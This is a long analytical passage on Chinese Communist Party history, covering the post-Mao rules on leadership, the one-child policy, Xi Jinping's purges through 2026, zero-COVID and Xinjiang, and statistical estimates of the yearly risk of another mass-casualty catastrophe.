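Families now had food in the house, and a shortage in one county raised prices and drew in grain from elsewhere. Villagers could leave to look for work, and over the following decades well over a hundred million did. The state set up a special grain reserve in 1990 and could buy grain abroad with its export earnings. To repeat the Leap, a leader would have to take the land back from hundreds of millions of farmers before he could strip their villages of grain, which would be much harder than overriding a clause in the party's constitution.

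Administration also became more professional. The government recruited officials by examination, used sample surveys to check reported output and, in 1983, made falsifying statistics an offence. Officials still had reasons to exaggerate. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that local governments there had invented revenue figures for several years. But exaggerated harvest reports no longer left families hungry, because the state had stopped using them to decide how much grain to take.

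None of this would stop a leader from purging his colleagues or sending the army against a crowd. China still depended on the rules and habits of the party's leaders to prevent that.

### Whether the rules restrained anyone

The political scientist Andrew Nathan called the result "authoritarian resilience" in 2003. He argued that succession had become more orderly, promotion more dependent on merit, and institutions' roles more distinct. Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, describes a system that Deng and his colleagues built to prevent another dictator, with regular succession as its centrepiece.

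Joseph Fewsmith, in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021), doubts that such a system ever existed. He thinks leaders followed rules when the balance of power made it convenient and secured themselves by placing allies in key posts. Joseph Torigian reaches a related conclusion in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), which compares the struggles after Stalin and after Mao. He argues that Deng defeated Hua through his standing among the veterans and his support in the army, not by persuading a majority to prefer his policies, which were fairly similar to Hua's. Deng bent the party's procedures in the process.

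The removal of Hu Yaobang as general secretary fits this second view closely. In December 1986 students demonstrated for democracy in several cities, and Deng and other elderly leaders blamed Hu for tolerating liberal ideas. In January 1987 party veterans criticised him for almost a week at a "party life" meeting that had no power to remove him. An enlarged Politburo meeting then accepted his resignation. Seventeen senior members of the Central Advisory Commission attended alongside eighteen full members of the Politburo, although the commission's role was only to advise. Under the party's constitution the Central Committee elected the general secretary, but the committee did not confirm the change until October.

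That autumn Deng gave up his seat on the Politburo Standing Committee but wanted to keep command of the army. The party's 1982 constitution required the military chairman to be a Standing Committee member, so the party congress removed the requirement. The new Central Committee also secretly agreed to refer the most important questions to Deng for a final decision, less than six years after the party had banned one-man decisions.

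Hu's successor, Zhao Ziyang, told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev about the secret agreement on 16 May 1989. By then students had occupied Tiananmen Square. They had first gathered in April to mourn Hu, who died that month, and they were demanding a free press and action against corruption. Zhao wanted to calm the protests through dialogue. On 17 May the five members of the Standing Committee met at Deng's house to discuss martial law. In Zhao's account two favoured it, two opposed it, one took no clear side, and they never held a formal vote. Deng decided to send in troops.

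Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into Beijing. A military court later sent him to prison for five years, and his army marched under another commander. On the night of 3 June soldiers shot their way through the city. The authorities acknowledged more than 200 civilian deaths, while most independent estimates range from several hundred to a few thousand. The elders had already chosen Jiang Zemin to replace Zhao, and the Central Committee approved the change three weeks after the killing.

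Other veterans, including Chen Yun and Li Xiannian, supported Deng's use of force in 1989, so one could call it a collective decision. But most of that group held no seat in the bodies that the constitution had put in charge. By Zhao's count, martial law would have lacked a majority on 17 May if the Standing Committee had been free to decide. Fewsmith and Torigian's view explains these events much better than Nathan and Shirk's.

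The best evidence for institutionalisation is that later leaders gave up power. Jiang retired as general secretary in 2002 and as military chairman in 2004, and Hu Jintao gave up all his posts in 2012 and 2013. Such departures were rare in communist countries. Shirk writes that Jiang was the first ruler of one to leave office without dying or being overthrown, although Nguyen Van Linh had stepped down as Vietnam's party leader in 1991.

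The handovers were less regular than they looked. The 2002 succession followed a choice Deng had made in 1992, five years before his death, when he picked Hu Jintao as a future leader. Jiang kept command of the army for nearly two more years and left several allies on the Standing Committee. Qiao Shi, a senior rival, had retired in 1997 under an age limit of 70, while Jiang stayed on at 71. In 2002 Li Ruihuan, who was also not close to Jiang, retired under a new limit of 68. But Jiang did eventually leave, and the limit of 68, though it began as a way to remove a rival, held for the Standing Committee at the congresses of 2007 and 2012.

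Nathan and Shirk would expect leaders to have shared power between Deng's death and 2012 because the rules required it. Fewsmith and Torigian would expect roughly the same behaviour, but because neither Jiang nor Hu had Deng's prestige or his standing with the army. The two accounts differ on what a stronger leader would do, and Shirk herself concludes that the rules failed to stop Xi Jinping from restoring one-man rule. The rules may still have delayed its return.

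The Party treated fallen leaders much more leniently after Mao. Liu Shaoqi had died in custody in 1969. Hua Guofeng sat on the Central Committee until 2002, and Hu Yaobang kept his seat on the Politburo until his death. Zhao Ziyang spent more than fifteen years under house arrest, but the Party did not persecute everyone who had once worked for him. In 1966 and 1967 officials had turned on their superiors partly because they expected to be ruined along with them. Officials after Mao had less to fear from a superior's fall, so they had less reason to join an attack on him. Ordinary people did not get the same leniency in 1989, when courts sentenced to death some of the workers who had joined the protests.

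The 1989 crackdown was terrible, but it killed far fewer people than the Cultural Revolution. Party rules don't explain the difference, since Deng overrode them. He wanted to end the protests, keep the party in power and return to economic growth, whereas Mao wanted the upheaval to continue. If that is why fewer people died, China's relative safety in those years depended heavily on Deng's aims, and a later leader might have different ones.

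### The one-child policy

Collective leadership offers little protection against a bad idea that all the leaders share. On 25 September 1980, five weeks after Deng's speech against concentrated power, the Central Committee published an open letter asking party members to have only one child. Deng and Chen Yun both favoured strict birth control, and so did Hua Guofeng, whom they were pushing out of power.

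China's leaders believed that population growth would cancel out economic growth. Song Jian, a missile scientist, had calculated that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has shown how much his computer projections impressed leaders who wanted to govern scientifically after Mao. Social scientists who preferred a gentler limit had less influence, partly because Mao's campaigns had destroyed their disciplines. So the leaders were trying to avoid Mao's disregard for expertise when they adopted the one-child policy.

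The one-child policy never limited every couple in the country to one child. Provinces wrote their own regulations and gave couples permission to have a child. Those who had one without permission could face heavy fines or lose their jobs. According to the demographer Gu Baochang and three colleagues, about 35 per cent of the population lived under a strict one-child limit by the late 1990s. Another 54 per cent lived where rural couples could usually have a second child if the first was a girl. Most of the rest, including many members of ethnic minorities, could have two or more.

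Enforcement was harshest in 1983. The government ordered sterilisation for couples with two or more children, and doctors performed nearly 21 million sterilisations and more than 14 million abortions that year. Nobody knows how many were forced, but officials had targets to meet, and many accounts describe them taking women to clinics against their will. That year the United Nations gave one of its first two population awards to Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of the programme.

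In 1984, after villagers resisted, sometimes violently, the leadership told officials to avoid coercion and allow more second births. This correction was quicker than in 1959 and did not require a purge. The demographer Liang Zhongtang, who had argued for a two-child limit from the start, won permission to test it in Yicheng County, Shanxi.

The pressure returned around 1991, when Beijing made local party secretaries personally responsible for birth targets. An official who missed them could lose any chance of promotion, however well he did otherwise. Doctors again performed about 14 million abortions that year. Abuses continued in some places long afterwards. In 2005 the activist Chen Guangcheng collected testimony about forced abortions and sterilisations in Linyi, Shandong province. The national family planning commission admitted that officials there had broken the law, but a local court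 sent Chen to prison for more than four years on charges of damaging property and disrupting traffic.

The government has said that birth control prevented 400 million births. Many demographers think this gives the one-child policy far too much credit. Women averaged about 5.8 children in 1970 and about 2.7 in 1979, after a decade of later marriage, wider spacing between births and considerable official pressure. During the 1980s, when the one-child campaign was most violent, the average ranged from about 2.2 to 2.9. It fell below the level needed to replace the population only in the early 1990s. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong argue that rising incomes and education would have brought fertility down without the policy, as they did in other Asian countries. In Yicheng, where couples could have two children, the population grew no faster than in the rest of China.

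Daniel Goodkind, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, disagrees. In 2017 he estimated that without any birth restrictions since 1971, China would have had 360 to 520 million more people in 2015. The lower figure assumes that Chinese fertility would have followed Vietnam's, and the higher figure assumes that it would have followed the average of 16 other countries. Under the second assumption, he attributes about 400 million to the one-child programme itself. His critics reply that neither comparison shows what Chinese families would have chosen as the country grew richer so quickly. The size of the effect depends almost entirely on that choice, which no one can observe. But the Yicheng experiment gives good reason to doubt that so much coercion was necessary.

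The one-child policy did not kill people on the scale of the famine, although some parents killed or abandoned baby girls, and selective abortion left China with about 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls in the early 2000s. It is still discouraging as a test of shared power, because successive leaders kept it for 35 years. In 2004, when fertility had been below replacement for more than a decade, a group of Chinese demographers formally urged the leadership to relax the policy. Nobody purged them, but a general two-child limit did not take effect until 2016. Hundreds of thousands of officials made their living from enforcement, local governments collected the fines, and no leader before Xi pushed hard enough to overcome them. A leadership that needs broad agreement before it acts may be less likely to start a disastrous campaign, but it can also take much longer to end a harmful policy that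 most of its members once supported.

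## What remains of the constraints under Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping could end the one-child policy partly because he had gathered more power than Jiang Zemin or Hu Jintao held. By November 2026 he had led the party for fourteen years. He had abolished one of the rules meant to restrain a leader, ignored several others, and left many in place that still bound everyone except him.

### Term limits, retirement and succession

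The legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency on 11 March 2018, by 2,958 votes to 2. Ten days earlier, the party's newspaper had assured readers that this did not mean leaders would serve for life. It explained that the top party and military posts had no term limit and that the three offices ought to match. Even under the old limit, Xi could legally have kept those two more powerful posts and given up the presidency. But Jiang and Hu had both left the presidency on time, so the limit had at least given their colleagues a date by which to expect a change.

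The next event to watch is the 21st Party Congress, which will meet in Beijing in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). Most observers expect Xi to take a fourth term as party leader. Tatlow and Feng (2026) note in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again* that this term would run until 2032, when he will be 79, and mention that a Chinese entrepreneur living in Tokyo has written a letter calling on him not to stay on.

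The custom of retiring at 68 still applies to some leaders. In 2022 Xi stayed at 69 and kept General Zhang Youxia on the Politburo at 72, while the premier, Li Keqiang, and another Standing Committee member, Wang Yang, left at 67, though both were young enough to stay. Willy Lam, a China specialist quoted in Newtalk's *學者：中共五中全會為21大鋪路 習近平料連任3職未見接班人* (2026), notes that in 2027 the custom would let Ding Xuexiang stay but could retire Li Qiang, the current premier, and Cai Qi, who runs the party's central office. Ding will be the only one of the seven Standing Committee members still under 68. If Xi enforces the custom for everyone but himself, all his colleagues except Ding will be new to the committee, which will strengthen his position.

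Hu Jintao and Xi each spent years on the Standing Committee before taking over. Shirk notes that Xi broke with this practice in 2017 by not promoting a successor to be trained for the job, and he did not promote one in 2022 either. The commentator Deng Yuwen expects the 2027 congress to produce a pool of candidates instead of an heir. Officials born between about 1967 and 1975 would rotate through the big cities and provinces while Xi tested their loyalty and competence. Newtalk's *分析：誰將接替習近平？* (2026) summarises Deng's reasoning that if Xi intends to rule until about 2037, naming one person now would create a second centre of power. Xi also has trouble finding the right person, because a successor obedient enough to be safe may be too weak to govern, while an able one may drop Xi's policies once in office.

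In late October 2026 Lam described Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, as a favourite to become premier. On 24 November, Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) announced that he was suspected of severe violations of discipline and law. In *Another Politburo member goes down*, Bishop (2026) says he has no idea what Chen did and that recent rumours had concerned a different Politburo member. In *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, Yang (2026) sees the case as an example of a general problem for dictators, who have to arrange their succession but cannot tolerate an obvious successor. That would fit Mao's treatment of Liu Shaoqi, but it is still a guess as an explanation of Chen's fall.

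### Colleagues, cult and the verdict on Mao

Standing Committee members still have separate jobs. Li Qiang, for example, runs the cabinet, and Li Xi runs discipline inspection. Under Hu Jintao a member largely controlled his own field, but Xi heads the party commissions for the economy, national security, reform and foreign affairs. Since 2017 each Politburo member has had to send Xi an annual written report. Standing Committee members Li Qiang, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang all worked under him earlier in their careers. In 2024 the legislature wrote the party's leadership into the law governing the cabinet, although Deng had wanted the government to run its own affairs.

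The party still holds its formal meetings on schedule, which it did not do under Mao, but they show little sign of restraining anyone. The Central Committee's fifth plenum, or full meeting, in October 2026 "unanimously agreed" that the Politburo had done well, according to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026).

The party constitution still forbids all forms of personality cult. Since 2017 it has also contained Xi Jinping Thought, and Xi is the first leader since Mao to have a doctrine bearing his name in the constitution while in power. Children study the doctrine at school, and the October plenum credited him with another, Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building. Most people would call this a cult. Party officials run it, and it mostly gives them phrases to repeat, whereas Mao's cult gave him a following outside the party that he used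 against its officials.

In November 2021 the party adopted its first resolution on its own history since 1981 and kept the main judgements of the earlier one. The new resolution lists the Great Leap Forward and the communes among the party's mistakes. It says that Mao completely misjudged the political situation before the Cultural Revolution, and that the ten years of turmoil caused the worst losses since 1949. These passages are evidence against the claim that Xi has rehabilitated Mao.

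The party's 2021 resolution on its history explains the disasters less fully than the 1981 resolution did. The 1981 text described how power had become concentrated in one man's hands, and it called for collective leadership and an end to personality cults. The 2021 text acknowledges Mao's terrible errors but does not repeat that analysis, so a young official who read only the newer text would not learn why nobody stopped Mao. About half of the 2021 resolution covers the nine years after Xi took over.

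Learning about the Mao-era catastrophes in China has become harder under Xi. In 2013 he told officials not to use the successes of the reform era to discredit the Mao era. In 2016 the authorities took over *Yanhuang Chunqiu*, a history magazine where Yang Jisheng, the author of *Tombstone*, had been an editor. That year a Beijing court ordered another of its former editors, the historian Hong Zhenkuai, to apologise for questioning the official story of five wartime heroes. Since 2021, insulting the party's heroes and martyrs has been a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

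### The purges of 2023 to 2026

Xi began his third term in October 2022 with six generals under him on the Central Military Commission. Five have since been removed. Zhang Shengmin, who oversees discipline in the armed forces, is the only one left, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). In October 2026 the Central Committee promoted him to the Politburo, which otherwise had no army representative.

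The most important of the five was Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, whose father had fought alongside Xi's. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that the party expelled him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, on 21 September 2026. CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026) quotes the official claim that "exceptionally large sums of money" were involved. In January the army's newspaper had accused both men of undermining the system that gives the commission's chairman the final say. Both accusations may be true, since corruption in the army is common and Xi can choose when to punish it.

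Purges have also reached civilian members of the Politburo. Ma Xingrui, a former party secretary of Xinjiang, was the third Politburo member purged, according to Chronicle.lu's *China Purges 3rd Politburo Member in Deepening Anti-Graft Drive* (2026), and Chen Jining was the fourth.

| Official | Position | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Military Commission; defence minister | Dismissal October 2023, expulsion June 2024 |
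| Miao Hua | Military Commission | Suspension November 2024, expulsion October 2025 |
| He Weidong | Politburo and Military Commission | Expulsion October 2025 |
| Ma Xingrui | Politburo | Expulsion July 2026 |
| Zhang Youxia | Politburo and Military Commission | Investigation January 2026, expulsion September 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Military Commission | Investigation January 2026, expulsion September 2026 |
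| Chen Jining | Politburo | Investigation from November 2026 |

The Politburo has lost four of the 24 members it had in 2022. Earlier leaders also removed rivals and corrupt colleagues, but much less often. Between 1990 and 2022 the party brought down four sitting Politburo members (Chen Xitong, Chen Liangyu, Bo Xilai and Sun Zhengcai), while it announced the latest four cases within fourteen months. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026) calls the pattern unprecedented, which is right for the period since Mao.

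The October plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior figures, a record according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026). Only 279 of the 376 full and alternate Central Committee members elected at the 2022 party congress attended. Some of the missing quarter had died or may have been ill, so the number of absences doesn't show how many members were purged.

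These purges can be read as a sign of weakness, because Xi had approved all seven men for their posts and then decided that he could not trust them. They have also fairly clearly reduced the army's independence. In 1976 Mao's radical allies fell because Marshal Ye Jianying had enough standing among the troops to help arrest them. It is hard to name an officer today who could do the same.

### One-man rule through the party

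In *China's Age of Counterreform* (Minzner, 2024), the legal scholar Carl Minzner agrees with Shirk that one-man rule has returned, and argues that Xi is reviving other ruinous practices of the 1950s, such as tight party control of society. But Minzner does not think Xi shares Mao's aim of remaking society. In his account, the main goal today is to keep the regime stable.

Other scholars think the change is smaller. If Joseph Fewsmith is right that party leaders never let rules stand in their way, Xi had fewer constraints to destroy than Shirk supposes. Xi also rules differently from Mao. Mao called on students to attack the party, whereas Xi disciplines it through its own inspectors, who say they have punished 7.9 million people since 2012. Many of those people received only a warning, and no crowds took part in the punishments.

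Xi has personal reasons to fear disorder. Mao purged his father, Vice-Premier Xi Zhongxun, in 1962. During the Cultural Revolution, Red Guards persecuted the family, one of Xi's half-sisters died, and Xi spent nearly seven years in a poor village in Shaanxi. *The Party's Interests Come First* (2025), Joseph Torigian's biography of the father, describes how he remained devoted to the party despite what it had done to him. Xi seems to have concluded that the party needs more discipline rather than rivals.

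All this makes a second Cultural Revolution unlikely, but it is much less reassuring about a second Great Leap Forward. Mao carried out the Leap through an obedient party hierarchy, and a leader who dislikes chaos and controls every official's career could still order a disastrous policy and hear no objection.

### How many party members are believers

A disaster of that kind might be less likely if hardly anyone in the party still believed in its doctrine. The only figure in the debate about AI is a guess by Althaus and colleagues that 5 to 25 per cent of members are true believers. The popularity of feng shui, which the party regards as superstition, is decent evidence that many members ignore its teaching on religion, but it says little about their political beliefs, since someone can consult a feng shui master and still be certain that the party must rule forever.

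A survey could not easily do better. In a 2024 study in *The China Quarterly*, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested how honestly people in China answer political questions. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the party. The researchers gave other respondents a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal a view on any particular one. Support fell to between 50 and 70 per cent. Party members have more to lose than the public, so they would presumably be more careful.

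Althaus and colleagues also surveyed 1,084 people in several countries about punishment. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent of respondents consistently wanted evil people to suffer unbearably forever and thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it, compared with 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan. These answers have little to do with communism, so they can't be used to check the estimate for the party, but they suggest that a population can hold fanatical attitudes its government does not teach.

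Even at the bottom of the 5 to 25 per cent range, the party would still have about 5 million believers, far more than it needs to fill every important post. The proportion may not matter much, since the Great Leap Forward did not require most officials to be believers.

Xi's own beliefs now matter more. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who has met Xi many times, argues in *On Xi Jinping* (2024) that he is a sincere Marxist and nationalist whose ideas shape his policies. A more sceptical view is that Xi values doctrine because it holds the party together. Soon after taking office, he blamed the collapse of the Soviet Union on communists who had lost their convictions, a remark consistent with either view. Neither view suggests a goal as reckless as reaching communism within a few years, though Xi has shown that he can hold on to a less ambitious goal for too long.

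### Zero-COVID

China's campaign to eliminate COVID-19 is the best test of how Xi's government corrects itself. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new disease, and officials lost several weeks before they sealed off the city on 23 January 2020. After that, lockdowns, mass testing and closed borders kept the virus out of most of the country for two years. By early December 2022, China had reported a little over 5,200 deaths, while the United States had reported more than a million. At the American rate, about 4.6 million people in China would have died.

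State media said that Xi was personally directing the campaign against Covid-19, so doubting the campaign meant doubting him. In the summer of 2021 Zhang Wenhong, a well-known infectious disease doctor in Shanghai, suggested that the world would have to learn to live with the virus. Nationalists attacked him online, a former health minister criticised the idea in print, and his university investigated his old doctoral thesis before clearing him.

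In early 2022 the Omicron variant, which spread much faster, made elimination far more damaging. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months in lockdown that spring. Many ran short of food, and some patients died after hospitals turned them away. In September a bus taking people to quarantine in Guizhou crashed, killing 27 of them. The economy grew by 3 per cent that year, against a target of about 5.5 per cent.

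Xi had information about the alternative. In May 2022 Jun Cai and colleagues, many of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, published a model in *Nature Medicine* that projected about 1.55 million deaths from an uncontrolled Omicron wave. Their results also suggested that China could avoid overwhelming its hospitals by getting vaccines and antiviral drugs to vulnerable people and keeping some restrictions. The government could have used the time gained from lockdowns to prepare in this way. But in November only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster, and China had still not approved a foreign mRNA vaccine for its general population.

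On 5 May the party's Standing Committee called for a struggle against all words and deeds that questioned the policy. Censors removed comments by the head of the World Health Organization, who had called it unsustainable. Later that month Li Keqiang, who was then premier, told about 100,000 officials by video link that the economy was in some respects worse off than in 2020. This was a rare case of a senior colleague of Xi using his own area of responsibility to deliver bad news. Li announced help for businesses, but the lockdowns continued.

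On 11 November, three weeks after Xi secured his third term, the government relaxed some rules. On 24 November, a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Much of the city had been in lockdown for more than 100 days, and many people believed that barriers had trapped the residents or delayed the firefighters, which officials denied. Over the next few days people protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Some in Shanghai shouted for Xi to step down. On 7 December the government abandoned most restrictions.

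Nobody outside the leadership knows how much the protests mattered. Infections were already spreading faster than the controls could contain them, and local governments were running out of money for tests. The protests probably brought forward a decision that Xi would have had to make within months.

The virus then infected most of the country within a few weeks that winter, while pharmacies ran out of fever medicine. The government reported about 83,000 COVID deaths in hospitals by early February 2023. Hong Xiao and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* that year, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January. They extrapolated from obituaries at three universities to the whole country using internet search data, so the range is wide, from 0.7 to 4.4 million. Their central estimate is close to what Cai and colleagues had projected. Some of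 these people would have died whenever China reopened. The government is responsible for the deaths that vaccines, drugs and a planned reopening would have prevented, but no one has established how many there were.

Xi abandoned zero-COVID a little over eight months after Shanghai's lockdown began. During the famine, leaders knew of serious problems by early 1959 but began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, and death rates returned to normal in 1962. Xi's correction was clearly faster. He also gave way within two weeks of the protests, whereas Mao had answered a private letter with a purge that made the famine worse.

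Most of the pressure on Xi came from outside the party's rules. City residents could film the lockdowns and share the footage faster than censors could delete it. The lockdowns also hurt the urban middle class and officials' own families, while the famine had mostly killed villagers whom the leadership never saw. There is no public evidence that any party body advised Xi to change course or that the rule protecting opinions voiced in party meetings helped anyone. No senior leader was punished for the mistakes either. Li Qiang, who had run Shanghai during its lockdown, became premier, and in February 2023 the Standing Committee declared a "decisive victory". Police detained some of the protesters.

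Because zero-COVID was Xi's own policy, officials kept it going after it had stopped making sense, but for the same reason he could end it almost overnight. The one-child policy, which was not tied to a single leader, lasted far longer. The change in 2022 came so quickly that hospitals had almost no time to prepare.

### Xinjiang

The people who died in the Ürümqi fire were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whom the Xinjiang authorities had been detaining in camps since 2017. Researchers estimate that the camps held as many as a million people, or more, most without trial. The government called them vocational training centres and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated, but by then courts had also sent hundreds of thousands of people in the region to prison. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.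 The number who died in custody is unknown. There is no evidence of deaths on the scale of Mao's campaigns, but the state broke up families and forced many women to use contraception or undergo sterilisation.

None of the pressures that ended zero-COVID applied in Xinjiang. Uyghurs could not protest safely, mass detention did not affect most other Chinese, and the leadership regarded the policy as a success because terrorist attacks had stopped. Some officials objected. According to internal documents that *The New York Times* published in 2019, Wang Yongzhi, the party secretary of Yarkand county, worried that the detentions would damage the local economy and anger Uyghurs. He quietly released more than 7,000 people from the camps. The party removed and prosecuted him, and made officials across Xinjiang listen to his confession. In 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations into party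 members in the region for failings in the fight against separatism, over twenty times as many as the year before.

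## How far the record predicts future catastrophes

Xi faces fewer constraints than any Chinese leader since Mao, but that alone isn't enough to estimate how likely another catastrophe is. The simplest estimate divides the number of past catastrophes by the number of years in which one could have begun. This gives a hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe of a given size begins.

### The hazard rate

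Suppose we count disasters that killed at least a million people. Two began in the 27 years between the founding of the People's Republic and Mao's death:

2 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 per cent a year.

None has begun in the 50 years since. If catastrophes had kept arriving at random at the old rate, the chance of such a long quiet spell would have been

e^(−0.074 × 50) ≈ 0.025,

or about one in forty. So the danger probably fell.

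This calculation overstates how much we know, because two events are too few to establish a rate of exactly 7.4 per cent a year. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the Mao years runs from about 0.9 to 27 per cent a year, and at 0.9 per cent, 50 years without a catastrophe would be more likely than not. If the rate had never changed and two catastrophes had fallen at random in the 77 years since 1949, the chance of both falling in the first 27 would be (27/77)², or about one in eight. The dates are therefore suggestive at best, and household farming, grain imports and the end of mass campaigns are much better evidence that the rate changed.

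The current rate is even harder to estimate. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 50 quiet years, this gives an upper bound of 3/50, or 6 per cent a year, so the quiet years alone cannot rule out a rate almost as high as Mao's. They are also consistent with the danger having vanished completely. The upper bound would fall to 1 per cent only after about 300 quiet years.

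An estimate therefore has to include a judgement about causes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Mao-era conditions return, meaning a leader whom nobody can stop and who is trying to transform society quickly. If the old rate then applied, the hazard from this source would be

0.10 × 7.4% ≈ 0.7% a year.

Over ten years that comes to about 5 per cent. If each future disaster killed as many people as the average of Mao's two, the expected loss would be roughly 65,000 to 120,000 deaths a year. The 10 per cent is illustrative and does not come from data. Readers who prefer 2 or 30 per cent can scale the result.

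The years under Xi provide a little evidence about that number. Someone who in 2012 saw a 10 per cent chance that his rule would immediately recreate Mao-era conditions should, after fourteen years without a catastrophe, have lowered that estimate to about 4 per cent. But Xi removed the constraints gradually. If we count from 2018, when the legislature abolished presidential term limits, the estimate falls only to about 6 per cent.

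### One leader or 77 years

These results depend on which events count as catastrophes. If the threshold were half a million deaths, the executions of the early 1950s would be a third catastrophe, and the rate under Mao would rise to 11 per cent a year. The quiet period is also open to dispute, because the central estimate of excess deaths when China abandoned zero-COVID is larger than most estimates for the Cultural Revolution. But it would be odd to treat the two as the same kind of event, since the same rule would count America's COVID deaths as a catastrophe too.

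A more serious problem is that the two original catastrophes are hardly independent. Both began under Mao, and the second grew out of the first, because he turned on the colleagues who had repaired the damage. If we count leaders instead of years, China has had one catastrophic ruler out of six (Mao, Hua Guofeng, Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi). That is 17 per cent, but with so few leaders the 95 per cent range runs from less than 1 per cent to 64 per cent.

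Statisticians call the group of cases used for such an estimate a reference class. Here are some that a reasonable person might choose.

| Reference class | Disasters with a million deaths or more | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| China under Mao | 2 in 27 years | 7.4% |
| China since Mao | 0 in 50 years | Anything up to 6% |
| China under the party, all years | 2 in 77 years | 2.6% |
| Chinese leaders since 1949 | 1 leader in 6 | 1.3%, at 13 years per leader |
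| Other communist countries | 4 to 6 in about 750 years | 0.5 to 0.8% |
| China from 1849 to 1949, famines only | 6 in 100 years | 6% |

The row for other communist countries is rough. It adds up the years of communist rule in the Soviet Union, Mongolia, eight eastern European countries, North Korea, Vietnam, Cuba, Laos, and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. Four disasters clearly qualify: the Soviet famines that began in 1921, 1932 and 1946, and the Khmer Rouge's rule. Stalin's Great Terror and North Korea's 1990s famine may or may not have killed a million people each.

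The highest rate in the table is about fifteen times the lowest, and more careful counting would not remove that gap. We have to decide which past cases resemble China today in whatever caused the deaths. China is still communist and again has a dominant leader, but it is no longer a poor farming country.

### Famines before 1949

The last row of the table makes it harder to blame the party alone. In *The Ripple that Drowns?*, Ó Gráda (2007) compares the Great Leap famine with earlier Chinese famines. A famine in 1849 reportedly killed nearly 14 million people, and one in northern China from 1876 to 1879 killed perhaps 9.5 to 13 million. Millions more died in the north and north-west in the late 1920s, in Sichuan in 1936 and 1941, and in Henan in 1943, though some of these tolls are little better than guesses. With six famines in a century, China had disasters of this size almost as often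 before the communists as under Mao, even without counting its rebellions and wars.

China was also extremely poor. By one set of estimates, its output per head in 1950 was lower than that of every African country in 1980 except Chad. Sichuan and Anhui, which had nearly half of the Leap's excess deaths but only a sixth of the population, had suffered repeated famines before. Ó Gráda thinks the famine of 1959 to 1961 was the largest ever in absolute numbers but probably not relative to population. If it killed 15 million people, it killed a smaller share of the population than the famine of the 1870s, but if it killed 30 million, its share was larger, at about 4.6 per cent against less than 4 per cent.

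He still holds the government responsible for many millions of deaths. Earlier famines usually came with war or severe drought under a weak state, unlike the one that began in 1959. Poverty explains why a bad policy killed so many people, but not why the leaders adopted it or kept it going, and it explains even less about the Cultural Revolution.

China's present wealth therefore greatly reduces the danger of famine but not the danger of a violent political campaign. At the Cultural Revolution's death rate, such a campaign today would kill two to three million people. That is far fewer than the famine killed, but it would still make the campaign one of the worst political disasters since 1945.

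### Why most of the deaths come from a few events

Averages also mislead because the sizes of such disasters vary so widely. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme events are common and large enough to account for much of the total. Deaths from mass violence follow this pattern, unlike human height, since nobody is ten times taller than average. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists 116 atrocities, ten of which account for 68 per cent of the deaths.

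Those ten killed an average of about 18 million people each, compared with 0.8 million for the other 106. Someone who had seen only a few of the 116 would probably have seen none of the ten, and would put the average at about a third of its true value of 2.3 million. Fifty years of Chinese history that include the Tiananmen killings and the Xinjiang camps can likewise lead us to underestimate the average size of a catastrophe.

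Any precise forecast is weaker because a few events dominate the total, so adding or removing one changes the answer considerably. The list leaves out the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800. With a different starting date, the ten worst atrocities would be rather different.

### Do autocracies have wider tails?

Because China is a single case, researchers have looked for the same pattern in many countries. Mass death is rare and almost every country has figures for economic growth, so most of them measure growth, which is indirect evidence about catastrophes.

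In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth. A bad economy can bring down a leader, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. They therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

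Growth changed more after these leaders' deaths than it normally did from one period to the next. A leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six) added roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The effect was 2.1 points among autocrats, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Growth could rise or fall sharply after an autocrat's death, so the effect of the next leader was hard to predict.

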